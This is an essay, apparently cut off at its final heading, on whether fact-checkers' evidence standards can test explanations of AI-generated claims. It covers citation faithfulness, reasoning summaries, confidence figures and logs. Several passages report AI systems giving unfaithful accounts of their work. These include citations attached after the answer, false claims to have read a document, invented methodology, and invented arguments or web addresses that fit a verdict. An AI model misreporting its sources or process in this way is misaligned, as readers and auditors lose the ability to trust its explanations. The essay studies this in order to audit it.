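# Fact-checkers' evidence standards as a test for explanations of AI-generated claims

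## What fact-checkers publish and what AI systems offer as explanation

Fact-checking organisations investigate claims already in public circulation and publish a verdict with the evidence for it. AI systems that answer factual questions also offer grounds for believing their answers, including links, reasons and sometimes visible reasoning. Fact-checkers hold their evidence to the demanding standard that a stranger should be able to repeat the check. Whether a reader could hold an AI system's explanation to the same standard depends on what fact-checkers publish and what the explanation contains.

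### External fact-checking and its four steps

Graves and Amazeen (2019), in *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*, distinguish an older and a newer meaning of "fact-checking". In the older one, a newsroom confirms the details of a story before printing it. *Time* and *The New Yorker* set up the first departments for this in the 1920s. In the newer one, usually called external fact-checking, an organisation publishes an analysis of a public claim made by someone else, such as a politician's statement or a rumour on social media. Snopes began doing this for online rumours in 1995, and FactCheck.org (2003) and PolitiFact (2007) made it a recognised form of political reporting in the United States. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active projects in 116 countries and 70 languages on 1 June 2026 for the Duke Reporters' Lab, which has tracked the field since 2014.

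Readers see more of the evidence in external fact-checking than in internal fact-checking. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes internal fact-checking as checking one's own story, or a colleague's, before it runs. The public rarely sees this work, so readers have to take the publication's word that somebody checked the article. External fact-checkers are often contradicting a public figure and can't expect readers to take their word for it, so they put the evidence in the article. Graves and Amazeen describe a "broadly scientific ethic" in which any reasonable observer should be able to reproduce the analysis. A check is *replicable* when its author has documented it fully enough for another person to repeat it. That person may still weigh the sources differently and reach a different verdict, but both can then see where they disagree.

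*Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) describes fact-checking in four steps, drawing on earlier studies of fact-checkers in many countries.

1. **Choosing a claim.** At Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, staff search newspapers, websites and social media, and AI tools look for repeats of claims the charity has already checked. Some candidates drop out here. An opinion can look like a factual claim, and Full Fact doesn't check opinions.
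2. **Finding evidence.** Fact-checkers look for *primary sources*, meaning the original record, dataset, document or witness. For a claim about migration, that would be the migration office's own figures, and a newspaper's report of those figures would not do. If the records don't settle the matter, the checker contacts officials or academics. Sometimes the evidence that would settle it never turns up or doesn't exist, which leaves an *information gap*.
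3. **Reaching a verdict.** Most organisations use a scale of labels, of which PolitiFact's Truth-O-Meter is the best known. Others think a label flattens the matter and write a verdict of a sentence or more, which can separate the part of a claim that holds from the part that doesn't.
4. **Writing it up.** Full Fact's *How we fact check* describes articles that open with the claim and the conclusion and then take the reader through the evidence. A second researcher reviews each article before it goes out. PolitiFact lists its sources for every fact-check, adds a short summary for hurried readers, and links to a page explaining how it chooses claims and ratings.

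A published fact-check contains an *evidence trace*, a record that links each claim to its sources and to the steps the checker took to find and weigh them. The profession's codes formally require much of this. A reader who doubts the verdict can use the trace to repeat the work.

### What an AI system can offer

When a language model writes an answer, it can draw on what its parameters retain from training, loosely called its memory, and on the text in its input, including any pages a search tool has fetched. A sentence may look the same whichever source it came from, so anyone who wants to trace it has to rely on whatever accompanies it.

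| Kind of explanation | What the reader gets | Who or what produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A link or reference attached to a statement | Usually the model, as it writes; in some systems, a search that runs after the answer is complete |
| Written rationale | Reasons stated in the answer itself | The model |
| Reasoning text | The step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, also called chain of thought | The model |
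| Summary of reasoning text | A shorter version of that text | A model, sometimes a different one from the model that answered |
| Confidence figure | A percentage or score | The model, if it writes the number; software, if it calculates the number from the model's output |
| Log | A record of searches, opened pages and tool results | The software surrounding the model |

Citations seem closest to a fact-checker's source list, but AI systems can produce them in several ways. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) compares the main ones. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, software retrieves documents and gives them to the model before it answers. In one method, the model writes the whole answer first, and a later step searches for pages that agree with it. In another, the model sees documents before answering, but a separate search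 afterwards supplies the citations. Neither kind of citation can show what the model used, because the system chose it after the answer was written. A model can also write the answer and its citations together, in which case the citations might reflect what it used, but this isn't guaranteed.

The written rationale is the oldest kind of explanation listed here. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* (2020), a survey of systems that predict whether claims are true, treats explanation as the system giving reasons for its predictions. Today's chatbots give reasons in ordinary prose. For example, a chatbot might write that a figure is reliable because it comes from an official census. The model generates that reason in the same way as the figure, so the reason also needs to be checked.

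Readers often can't see a model's reasoning text, which comes before the answer and can look like a transcript of the work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, does return it, in a separate field documented in *Thinking Mode*. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide to this feature in its Claude models, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but Claude Fable 5.2 returns no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers an optional summary.

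OpenAI's own sample shows how loosely such a summary can relate to an answer. The question is what the capital of France is, and the answer is one plain sentence naming Paris. The summary describes the answer as well known, then includes the idea of adding a hint of the city's charm, given its history, art and culture. Nothing in it is obviously wrong, but most of it concerns style, and it contains no source a reader could open.

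A confidence figure gives the reader even less information. "92% confident" might be a phrase the model wrote, or a score that software computed from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible outputs. These deserve different treatment, but the reader can't tell from the number alone which one it is, or what evidence would raise or lower it.

The log differs from the other explanations because software writes it while the model works. It matters most for *research agents*, AI systems that search, open pages and write a cited report. OpenAI's web search tool, for example, returns the answer and its citations in one item and records searches, page visits and text searches within a page in separate items. A developer can also request the full list of addresses the model consulted, which is often longer than the list it cites. The model chooses what to search for but doesn't write the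 log entries, so a log can contradict the model's own description of its work. Logs can also be incomplete. OpenAI notes that a search entry usually, but not always, includes the query, and a log can show that the model received a page without showing how the model used it.

### Support, justification and causal account

Wallat and colleagues give an example that separates several ideas covered by the word "explanation." A user asks a model for the capital of Germany, and the software gives the model two documents. One states that Berlin is the capital, and the other states that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" and cites a document.

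A cited passage *supports* a claim if a careful reader could conclude the claim from that passage. Checking this requires only the claim and the passage. The first document supports the answer. The second mentions Berlin but doesn't support the answer, because a city can have excellent nightlife without being a capital.

Suppose the model cites the first document but would have answered "Berlin" anyway, because it had learned the answer in training. It attached the document because the document supported that answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes this possibility, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call it post-rationalisation, in which the model writes the answer first and then cites a passage that looks close enough. The reader has a true claim and a page that supports it. The page is a *justification*, meaning reasons and evidence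 that show a claim is warranted, however its author came to believe it.

A *causal account*, by contrast, describes what actually produced an answer. The citation is fine if it means "you can verify this here", but false if it means "the model got this from here". An explanation is *faithful* when it is a correct causal account of the model's answer, so this one is unfaithful even though the claim is justified. A model that really did take the answer from the first document would produce exactly the same text and citation, so readers can't distinguish the two cases by reading more carefully.

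Wallat and colleagues turn this into a definition of a faithful citation. Let *s* be a statement the model generated, and *A* the set of documents it retrieved. Citing a document *a* for *s* is faithful if three conditions hold:

- *a* belongs to *A*;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

On this definition support is necessary for a faithful citation but doesn't suffice. There is some advantage in judging the last two conditions separately, because a model can also rely on a passage and misread it. The citation then points to the true origin of an unsupported claim. *Citation faithfulness*, in the narrower sense that the model relied on the passage it cites, is compatible with the claim being wrong. (Some earlier papers use "answer faithfulness" for what is here called support, so the same word can stand for either property.)

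The causal condition is harder to apply when a model processes a document but could have given the same answer without it. The condition is naturally read as requiring that the answer would have been different without the document, so this case would fail it. But it seems too quick to conclude that the document played no part. Such cases arise most easily with familiar facts, such as the capital of Germany.

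If the claim were all that mattered, I think a reader who opens the page, finds the sentence about Berlin and sees that the claim holds up would have no need to care about the causal account.

Most readers don't open every cited page, and they treat citations as a sign that the system works from its sources. This can mislead them when facts change. Ryan's census counted a high of 464 active fact-checking projects in 2024 and 437 in June 2026. A system that reads the census will update its answer when the census changes, but one that answers from memory may keep giving the 2024 figure. Its accuracy on stable facts such as capital cities doesn't show how well it handles changing numbers. Wallat and colleagues add that documents in law and medicine can be so complex that it is hard to check whether they support an answer, which leaves readers relying more on how the system reached it.

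### Acceptance criteria

An *acceptance criterion* is a condition that an explanation must meet before anyone relies on it, and that someone other than the author can check. The *auditor* is the person or program that checks it.

Researchers have proposed lists of properties that a good explanation should have. Warren and colleagues cite one made for fact-checking, under which an explanation should be actionable, causal, coherent, context-full, interactive, parsimonious, chronological and impartial. They object that the list reflects what developers assume makes a good explanation and isn't grounded in what fact-checkers need. The list is also hard to use in an audit, because most of these words name a quality without giving a test for it, so two auditors could disagree about whether a paragraph is coherent.

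"Chronological" is easier to work with. It means an explanation should reflect when a statement was made and what information was available then. For a claim containing a number, the test could be whether the cited source gives that figure for the date in the claim. Suppose an AI system asserts that 464 fact-checking projects were active in June 2026 and cites Ryan's census. The auditor finds 464 listed for 2024 and 437 for June 2026, and rejects the explanation, however well written it is.

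A criterion is useful only if it can reject some explanations. If 95% of sound explanations read clearly and 95% of unsound ones do too, which is plausible for systems that write fluently about anything, clarity doesn't help an auditor tell them apart. If 95% of sound explanations pass the date test but only 10% of unsound ones do, a pass multiplies the odds that an explanation is sound by 9.5. (These percentages are invented for the arithmetic.) A condition that nothing can pass is equally useless, so a demand that the model prove it relied on a page is not a criterion until somebody specifies what would count as proof.

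The requirement that someone other than the author can do the checking also means that an auditor can't simply ask the model whether it used the page, because the reply would be more text from the model that needs checking. The log is better evidence. If a model reports having read a document in full and a complete log shows that the document never reached it, the report is false. A missing "open page" entry is weaker evidence, because search results can also carry text from a page into the model's context. The log would not help in the Berlin example, because the document arrived, the model cited it, and the entries would look the same whether or not the model relied on it.

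Fact-checkers mostly avoid this problem. A checker may suspect that a claim is false before looking at any evidence, but the published article doesn't need to mention the hunch, because readers can test the evidence without it. An evidence trace justifies the verdict, and readers seldom need to know what led the checker to it. Readers of AI answers sometimes do want to know how the model got there, and they may expect an "explanation" to tell them. This raises two questions. Can conditions drawn from fact-checkers' practice separate AI explanations whose evidence supports the claim from those whose evidence doesn't? And can any of those conditions establish whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer?

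## What the two main fact-checking codes require

Two networks certify fact-checking organisations, and each judges applicants against a written code. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), part of the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit in the United States, launched its Code of Principles in 2016. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) followed in 2022 with a code that more than 40 organisations contributed to. Full Fact went through both assessments in 2023. Facebook has used IFCN's list of certified organisations to choose its fact-checking partners, and EFCSN's *Public comment by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network on third-party fact-checking* (2025) lists EFCSN membership as one condition for European organisations to join the same programme.

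The promise that readers can repeat a check is the oldest part of the codes. Full Fact's *International Factchecking Network Code of Principles* reproduces the original wording, in which signatories undertake to give sources in enough detail for readers to do so. Standards for the quality and number of sources came later. Poynter reported that signatories had voted for them by an overwhelming majority, and the new version of the code took effect in April 2020. It almost tripled the number of criteria, to 31 (Orsek and Ozsoy, 2020, *IFCN's Code of Principles Transparency Report for 2020*). The text online in February 2026, IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, still gives that number.

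The European evidence clauses have been just as stable. Those in EFCSN's *European Code of Standards for Independent Fact-Checking Organisations* (2022) match those in the 2024 web version, the *Code of Standards*. However, the network has changed who may apply, for instance by adding Russia to the eligible countries.

### The clauses as yes-or-no tests

Much of both codes concerns funding, ownership and the political activities of staff. Only about ten of IFCN's 31 criteria cover the content of a fact-check. The ones about evidence, together with their European counterparts, can be summarized as eight tests.

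| Test | Code | What an assessor can look at |
|---|---|---|
| **Replication.** Could a reader find all the significant evidence again from what the article gives? | Both | Links, names and dates of datasets, calculations |
| **Primary source.** Does each point rest on the best original source available, or else does the author explain the use of a secondary one? | Both | Where each link ends, and whether an original exists |
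| **Second source.** Does more than one source back the claim, unless only one is relevant? | Both | The number of sources for each part of the claim |
| **Both sides.** Does the article include relevant evidence for the claim as well as against it? | Both | The article, and what a separate search turns up |
| **Interests.** Does the author disclose any interest that might colour a source's evidence? | Both | Who funds or employs the people and bodies cited |
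| **Second editor.** Did someone other than the author edit the article before publication? | European only | The organisation's account of its process |
| **No overstatement.** Does the conclusion stay within the evidence? | European only | The verdict, set beside the evidence for it |
| **Corrections.** Has the organisation corrected known mistakes where readers will see the correction? | Both | Correction notes and the corrections policy |

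Some of this seems to be copied into the European code from IFCN's. The European clause on secondary sources uses IFCN's term "the applicant" for the organisation, in the middle of a list about "operations". Elsewhere the codes differ in ways that could change a result. IFCN applies the second-source test to every key element of a claim, while the European minimum of two sources covers only the central claim. For example, an invented claim that burglaries rose 12% because of a new sentencing law has at least two key elements, the rise and its cause, and IFCN's rule requires more than one source for each.

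The European code is stricter about anonymous sources and corrections. Both networks let a fact-checker withhold a name to protect someone's safety, but EFCSN requires named sources or material evidence to corroborate what the unnamed source said. If a mistake changes the conclusion, EFCSN also requires the correction note to explain how the mistake happened.

An assessor can't settle all eight tests by reading the article. Missing links are easy to see, but the assessor has to search for other evidence to judge whether what the article used was the "best available". The same is true of contrary evidence, because an article that omits it looks the same as one on a subject where there was none. The published text usually doesn't show whether a second editor was involved, so the assessor has to rely on the organisation's word or its internal records.

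Neither code requires the two sources in the second-source test to be independent of each other. Two newspapers repeating the same press release would pass, and fact-checkers would have to rely on the primary-source test to catch the problem.

### How the networks judge compliance

An application begins with the organisation's own answers. For IFCN's first criterion, Full Fact had to show where its website states its legal status, and it pointed to the charity and company numbers in the footer of every page. The assessor, Ben Luria, marked the criterion "Compliant" based on that answer (IFCN, 2023). Criteria about evidence take more work to assess, because someone has to read the fact-checks.

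IFCN draws its assessors from a pool of journalism professors, researchers and media consultants. Orsek and Ozsoy report that the pool had 168 people in 2020, that 42 of them assessed an application that year, and that they had 34 pages of guidelines to help them interpret the code. The assessor makes a recommendation and the advisory board votes. Approval takes six votes, and only board members from certified organisations vote.

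The European network assigns two assessors to each application. They don't know each other's identity, and neither may work for a member organisation. A Governance Body, which EFCSN describes as 11 people elected by the members, makes the final decision. It must hear the assessors but can overrule them with a two-thirds majority. Both networks therefore have outsiders examine the applicant but leave the decision to fellow fact-checkers.

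Certification expires, so European members reapply every two years, a cycle that EFCSN's *Transparency should not be weaponised* (2026) confirmed in October 2026. IFCN originally reviewed signatories every year, but those with five successful renewals now have two years between reviews, according to *As threats grow fact checkers double down on standards IFCN report finds*, which put the number of certified organisations at 182.

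Most of the common reasons for rejection in 2020 were unrelated to evidence. Orsek and Ozsoy list applicants that weren't legally registered, published too few fact-checks, spent too little of their output on matters of public interest, or had links to a state or a politician. They also list IFCN's whole section on sources, under which rejected applicants had given no sources in their fact-checks or had relied on sources too weak for the purpose. Problems with corrections policies more often led to a request for changes than to rejection. Organisations tended to define what their policy covered but forget to say what it didn't cover.

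The frequency of each failure is unknown, and the overall rejection rate is unclear because the report's figures conflict. The 81 acceptances and 36 pending cases account for all 117 applications, but the report also mentions more than 15 rejections.

A more basic limit is that assessors certify organisations based on a sample. In EFCSN's *Verified Members* (2023), the record of Full Fact's European assessment, one assessor reports that a random sample of six fact-checks complied fully with the charity's stated methodology. If a tenth of an organisation's fact-checks broke the code, six chosen at random would all be clean 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power), even if the assessor never missed a breach. At the usual 95% level, a clean sample of six rules out only breach rates above about 39%. Ruling out rates above 10% would take 29 clean fact-checks. A sample of six may still be enough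 to catch an organisation that habitually leaves out its sources, the kind of failure that IFCN's rejections suggest.

Assessors can also disagree. On another criterion in the same record, one rated Full Fact "Compliant" and the other chose "Needs more info". The network publishes both ratings, so readers can see such disagreements, but nobody seems to have measured how often they happen. Gehrke and Heinrich (2026) interviewed 16 assessors and board members from the two networks for *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* and note that little is known about the assessment process.

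Between reviews, the networks rely on complaints. IFCN received 167 complaints about 11 signatories between April and December 2020 and judged 14 complaints legitimate. Most of the others concerned individual fact-checks on Facebook, which IFCN doesn't adjudicate. The European network also won't examine an individual article unless the breach of the code is significant. Its sanctions range from a private reprimand to expulsion with a ban on reapplying for three to five years. Readers can therefore infer something about an organisation's habits from the badge on its website, but much less about the article they are reading.

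### One statistical claim, link by link

A claim made by the European network, EFCSN, in August 2025 shows how the tests work on a real number. In a comment to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, EFCSN defended Meta's third-party fact-checking programme. Fact-checkers in the programme rate posts, and Meta labels the false ones and demotes them, which means showing them to fewer people. EFCSN stated that fewer than 4% of appealed fact-checks on Facebook end in reinstatement, compared with more than 60% for other moderated content, and took this as evidence of accuracy. The code governs fact-checks and doesn't bind a policy comment like this one, but the claim is a useful example because it is short, sourced and made by the body that administers the tests.

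1. **From the sentence to the table.** The comment contains a table of complaints about demoted posts for October to December 2024. On Facebook, users complained about 76,161 demotions of fact-checked posts and Meta lifted 2,477 of them, which is 3.25%. Anyone can repeat the division, so this half of the claim passes the replication test.
2. **From the table to the source.** The counts come from Meta's transparency reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act. These are the original records, so the primary-source test is met. Meta is also the only party with the full counts, so the exception to the second-source test applies. The link is less helpful, because it leads to a page that collects the reports and leaves the reader to find the right one.
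3. **The figure for comparison.** EFCSN doesn't show how it arrived at "over 60%". Adding up the eight other Facebook categories with data gives 117,752 demotions lifted out of 148,243 complaints, or 79%. Averaging the eight percentages gives 62%, which is probably what EFCSN did. The claim survives either way, but a reader has to guess at the method, so replication is only partly met.
4. **Evidence on the other side.** The table also covers Instagram, where Meta lifted 10.7% of the demotions of fact-checked posts that users complained about. One other category there, suicide and self-injury, had a lower rate still, at 1.8%. The headline comparison uses Facebook, where the contrast looks better, but the less favourable figures are in plain view. That is enough for the both-sides test.
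5. **Interests.** The comment is open about the link between EFCSN membership and Meta's programme. It doesn't mention that Meta gave the network a grant in 2024, which EFCSN discloses on its own website. On a strict reading this fails the interests test.
6. **From the figures to accuracy.** A lifted demotion is a different thing from a mistaken fact-check. Meta's software also applies existing ratings to posts that look the same, and it labelled more than 27 million pieces of content on Facebook this way in the second half of 2024. If the software matches the wrong post and Meta lifts the demotion, the original fact-check may be perfectly sound. Nor does a rejected complaint show that anyone looked at the evidence again. The figures are compatible with high accuracy but can't establish it, so the conclusion fails the no-overstatement test.

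The document does not indicate whether a second editor or corrections were involved, but it gives readers enough information to dispute its conclusion. A reader who had seen only the sentence about 4% and 60% could not have reached step six.

### What the codes leave out

Neither code has a scale of certainty. EFCSN requires its members to define any rating system they use, but an organisation can have six labels or none. Its rule against overstatement doesn't specify how strong a conclusion may be for a given amount of evidence. Two assessors could read step six above and disagree about whether "indicating high accuracy" goes too far, and nothing in the code would resolve the disagreement. Fact-checkers' ways of wording doubt come from practice and house style.

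The codes also don't require fact-checkers to list searches that found nothing. Fact-checkers have to reveal an information gap only indirectly, when they explain why they used a secondary source instead of a primary one. They do have to include relevant evidence on both sides, and under IFCN's code they should try to ask whoever made the claim for supporting evidence. If that person doesn't reply, the check can go ahead.

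Neither code requires fact-checkers to record their thought process. IFCN's methodology rule requires a general statement on the organisation's website about how it selects, researches and writes its checks. The European code comes closest for individual articles, because it requires whatever a reader needs to replicate the verification. But a reader can do that without following the checker's actual route, so an article can pass all eight tests without mentioning the hunch that prompted it.

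So the codes require a justification for a claim, but not an account of how the claim was produced. An AI answer could therefore pass all eight tests by citing good primary sources that the system attached after the model had written the answer.

### How often fact-checkers reach the same verdict

Fact-checkers that follow similar rules can still reach different verdicts. Chloe Lim's *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that only about one statement in ten had been checked by both. On those statements, the two agreed well about outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less about ratings in the middle, such as "Half True". Overall agreement was a Cohen's kappa of around 0.5, lower than social scientists usually accept when two people code the same material.

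Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If *p* is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and *e* is the share in which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

This makes a kappa of 0.5 hard to interpret. In an invented example, two fact-checkers use only "true" and "false", though real scales have more labels. If each rates half of all claims false, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 75%. If each rates 90% of claims false, chance agreement rises to 82%, and the same kappa means that they agree on 91%. Fact-checkers pick claims that seem doubtful, so lopsided ratings are likely.

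The different rating scales also make verdicts hard to compare. PolitiFact has six ratings, while the *Post* gives one to four "Pinocchios" and has a separate mark for true statements. A researcher has to decide which ratings correspond before counting disagreements, and this is hardest in the middle of the scale.

Sian Lee and colleagues found far less disagreement in a later and larger comparison, *"Fact-checking" Fact Checkers* (2023). They collected 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had checked. After adjusting for minor differences between ratings, they found one conflicting verdict. The adjustment accounts for much of this agreement, since treating neighbouring labels as equivalent removes the kind of disagreement that Lim counted. Snopes also checks many online rumours, which are often plainly false, whereas Lim looked at statements by politicians.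 The two results are compatible if fact-checkers nearly always agree on whether the evidence supports or contradicts a claim, but often differ on how strongly it does so.

Neither study tests the evidence trace. Two organisations can agree because both relied on the same faulty report. They can also publish the same figures from the same dataset but choose different labels because one gives more weight to a misleading implication, and in that case the traces would still be working well. An experiment to measure the quality of a trace would give only the sources and steps to people who had never seen the verdict, and have them try to repeat the check.

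## What fact-checkers and readers want from AI explanations

The codes set out what fact-checkers owe their readers. A fact-checker who uses an AI tool is in the reader's position and has to decide whether to accept the tool's output. Two studies led from the University of Copenhagen examine that decision. In one, researchers asked professional fact-checkers what an explanation from such a tool would need to contain. In the other, they showed members of the public AI verdicts with the evidence one click away, and recorded what people opened and whether they used the verdict.

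### What ten fact-checkers asked for

In June and July 2024, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents for about an hour each. Each talked through a claim they had checked recently, then described what they would want from a tool that did part of the work. Nine of the ten raised replicability, and nine raised verifiability, meaning evidence the fact-checker can look up and confirm. Eight wanted a tool to explain its uncertainty. By the researchers' count, only three raised faithfulness.

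These counts show how many people mentioned each theme, so they are a loose guide to how much it matters. The interview guide includes a question about what transparency means in fact-checking, but none about whether an explanation must match how the tool works, which could explain some of the gap between nine and three. The article's text also names four people with views on faithfulness, one more than its table.

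The interviewees asked for specific information. The right-hand column below lists ways an auditor could check a tool's answer to each request. These checks are inferences from what sources and logs can show.

| What fact-checkers wanted to know | How an auditor could check the answer |
|---|---|
| Which sources the tool checked | Compare the list with the log |
| Which search terms it used | Look in the log |
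| Why it chose a source | Open the source and judge its quality; what made the tool select it may stay unknown |
| Which passage mattered | Read the passage to see whether it supports the verdict; finding out whether it influenced the verdict takes an experiment |
| Why the tool is unsure | Look for the conflict or the weak source that the explanation names |
| What evidence is missing | Repeat the search |
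| Who built the tool, and on what data | Read the developer's documentation, if there is any |

An American journalist gave an example of the second request. A tool could report that it had searched everything a person tweeted in the past 12 months and narrowed the results with certain keywords. She could follow that explanation because journalists know what tweets are. She had also used a tool whose makers linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she doubted any journalist would understand.

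A Polish fact-checker's organisation avoids paid AI detectors because it wants readers to be able to replicate its checks. Few AI answers would fully meet that standard, since a reader may not have access to the same model, and the model may answer differently the second time. But readers can open the sources the model found, so a replicable AI answer has to rest on those.

Interviewees didn't need this much detail for every task. Most didn't much care how a tool picked out claims worth checking, because a bad suggestion does little harm and they could compare several tools. From tools that find evidence, they wanted just enough detail to check that the evidence was relevant and that the tool had interpreted it correctly. They needed the most detail from tools that give a verdict.

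They also disliked bare confidence figures. One asked what the difference between 65 and 74 was supposed to mean. Another said he would welcome a figure of 70% if the tool gave a reason, such as that the key report came from a scientist whose papers had often been retracted, but that the number alone would make him more sceptical. The reason is more useful because he can look up the retractions.

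Ordinary users have similar trouble with these figures. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans who use chatbots and found that they interpreted "confidence" in incompatible ways. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In the same project's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels slightly changed how accurate an answer seemed, but the effect vanished once participants learned whether the answer was right.

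The last major request concerned information gaps. If a tool returns only its best guess, a fact-checker can't tell when to consult an expert. Fact-checkers disagree on whether a gap is worth publishing. Three had abandoned claims for lack of evidence, while another thought readers should learn that a commonly repeated claim had no good data to support it.

### A clear explanation or an accurate one

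The interviewees disagreed about whether explanations must be faithful to how a tool works. Three of them, from Poland, Ireland and Zimbabwe, wanted explanations that were easy to follow and to pass on to readers, even if the tool worked some other way. The Polish fact-checker was thinking of software that detects manipulated video. She wanted it to show the signs of manipulation, and accepted that "maybe it's not working like that, inside this black box." But the American journalist worried that a tool describing its method might be "hallucinating the methodology."

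The two women disagree less than it seems, because they had different kinds of statement in mind. Suppose a detector flags a video, and its explanation points to a frame in which the speaker's lips don't match the sound. Anyone can check the frame, and if the mismatch is there, it is evidence of manipulation even if the detector reacted to something else. The frame is therefore a justification that the Polish fact-checker could show her readers in good conscience.

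When a tool reports that it searched 12 months of tweets and found none supporting a rumour, that result is useful only if the search took place. An invented search would give the fact-checker no evidence, however plausible it sounded. In this case, the tool's account of how it reached its result is part of the evidence, and an auditor would need the log to confirm it.

Even with this distinction, some risk remains in the first case. Real videos also contain odd frames, caused by compression or bad lighting, so a system that reaches a verdict on other grounds and then looks for a convincing frame will usually find one. A fact-checker who publishes that frame passes on weak evidence that the explanation made look strong. A clue that the tool didn't use therefore still has to support the verdict on its own.

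Fact-checkers don't publish faithful accounts of their own work either. Several struggled to say how they reach a verdict and mentioned instinct or experience. A Polish director said that research can be chaotic but the article should still proceed step by step. Warren and colleagues describe the published explanation as a straight path through what can be a labyrinth. The article leaves out the dead ends, and its author may not accurately remember what decided the verdict.

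Fact-checkers show more of their work inside the newsroom than they publish. Colleagues and editors review a draft before it appears, and the American journalist recalled redoing one fact-check about seven times as the story changed. The interviewees wanted to inspect an AI tool's output in the same way, so asking for every source it checked and every search it ran may not be unfair. They were asking for something closer to the working file an editor sees than to the finished article.

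The study included only ten people, three of them in Poland, so it can show what kinds of request exist but not how common each one is among fact-checkers. All the interviews were in English. Participants were also describing what they would want from tools that mostly didn't exist yet, and a fact-checker who asks for every search term in an interview might ignore the list when busy.

### The eight criteria from 2020

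Neema Kotonya and Francesca Toni had approached the same question from the developers' side. In *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, they took seven of their eight criteria from a general list of requirements for explaining machine learning and the eighth, impartiality, from the literature on journalism. They then applied the criteria to ten systems published between 2017 and 2020.

| Criterion | What it requires of an explanation | Systems credited, out of ten |
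|---|---|---|
| Actionable | It corrects the claim or shows which part is wrong | 0 |
| Causal | It rests on a full causal model of how inputs lead to the verdict | 0 |
| Coherent | It fits what the reader already knows, or at least the laws of nature | 3 |
| Context-full | The reader can understand the context | 10 |
| Interactive | The user can give the system feedback | 2 |
| Impartial | Bias in the evidence has not influenced it | 2 |
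| Parsimonious | It gives the necessary information with little repetition | 7 |
| Chronological | It respects when someone made the statement and what was known then | 0 |

The survey gave a system credit for a property if its design addressed that property at all, however badly. The two credits for impartiality went to systems that output logical rules instead of prose, and the survey considers such rules only a step towards impartiality.

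Warren and colleagues think their interviews give limited support to several of these criteria, including causality. However, they use "causal" differently from the 2020 survey. In the survey, a causal explanation needs a model of what produces the system's verdict, and could show a user which change to the input would have changed the output. In the discussion of the interviews, "causal" means that the explanation follows logical reasoning, which it can do without describing what produced the verdict. The interviews therefore support a demand for good justification, but provide much less evidence about whether fact-checkers need a causal account in the survey's sense.

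Parsimony fits fact-checkers' needs less well. They wanted explanations to point to specific evidence, but also to give enough detail for someone to repeat the work. One described telling readers which website to open, which database to use and which page to turn to. Cutting those directions would shorten the article but make the check harder to repeat. Warren and colleagues conclude that repeatability should take priority over brevity.

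The eight criteria omit the most important requests in the interviews, replicability and information gaps. However, the survey's section on future research calls for explanations of what evidence was lacking when a system can't reach a verdict, and of how earlier steps, such as selecting evidence, affect the result. It is fair to say that the list of criteria reflects developers' assumptions, but the survey had already described two of the gaps that fact-checkers raised four years later.

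### Articles written to fit a verdict

*Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) reports what four other experts from fact-checking organisations think a finished article should contain. They wanted it to explain where the claim came from, address each likely reading of it, and show how the evidence leads to the verdict. One said readers must be able to verify everything from the listed sources. Some organisations also want the article to explain why the claim was worth checking.

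Their objections to AI drafts follow from this. One expert said AI systems tend to summarise the evidence when they should be arguing from it. A summary can report five documents accurately without explaining why, together, they show that the claim is false. Another expert said language models invent arguments and web addresses to fit the verdict they are asked to defend.

The researchers built a writing system, QRAFT, based on these interviews. A person supplies the claim, the verdict and the evidence documents. One AI agent extracts relevant points and plans an outline, and a second writes the draft. A third agent edits the draft by asking the second ten questions about unclear passages and then listing changes. The second agent revises, and the cycle can run up to five times. QRAFT outperformed several earlier text-generation methods, but the professional fact-checkers who assessed it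 found its articles considerably worse than those by experts.

QRAFT used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, both now old models, so its writing quality is weak evidence of what current systems could do. Its order of work is more instructive, because the agents start with a verdict and build a case for it. The resulting article can justify the verdict, but it can't describe how anyone reached it, because that happened before QRAFT started. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry to a research competition in writing full fact-checking articles, whose prompt also ties the text to a verdict. A separate program repairs the citations after the model has finished writing.

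A system can also do the steps in the other order. *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (2025) describes one that starts by writing ten yes-or-no questions about a claim, five assuming it is true and five assuming it is false. It searches the web for each question, summarises what it finds, and answers "yes", "no" or "unverified". Software counts each kind of answer in each group, and a classifier turns the six counts into a verdict.

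A journalist using this system can see the answers, and the classifier receives only the counts produced from them. The explanation is therefore faithful by construction for the classification step. That guarantee doesn't cover the earlier step, in which a language model answers each question and may misread the summaries or draw on its memory.

The researchers showed the process and some worked examples to 103 journalists, nearly all with fact-checking experience. About 92% rated it at least adequately explainable. Their written comments often concerned how the system chose its sources and guarded against bias, although 83% had rated source selection at least adequately transparent. In 60% of ratings, they found its short summaries more credible than summaries by human fact-checkers. This result is very different from QRAFT's, perhaps because short summaries are easier to write than full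 articles. The journalists judged only two-thirds of the pairs to be factually aligned, so a summary that seems more credible may not match the professional's findings.

### Verdicts with the evidence one click away

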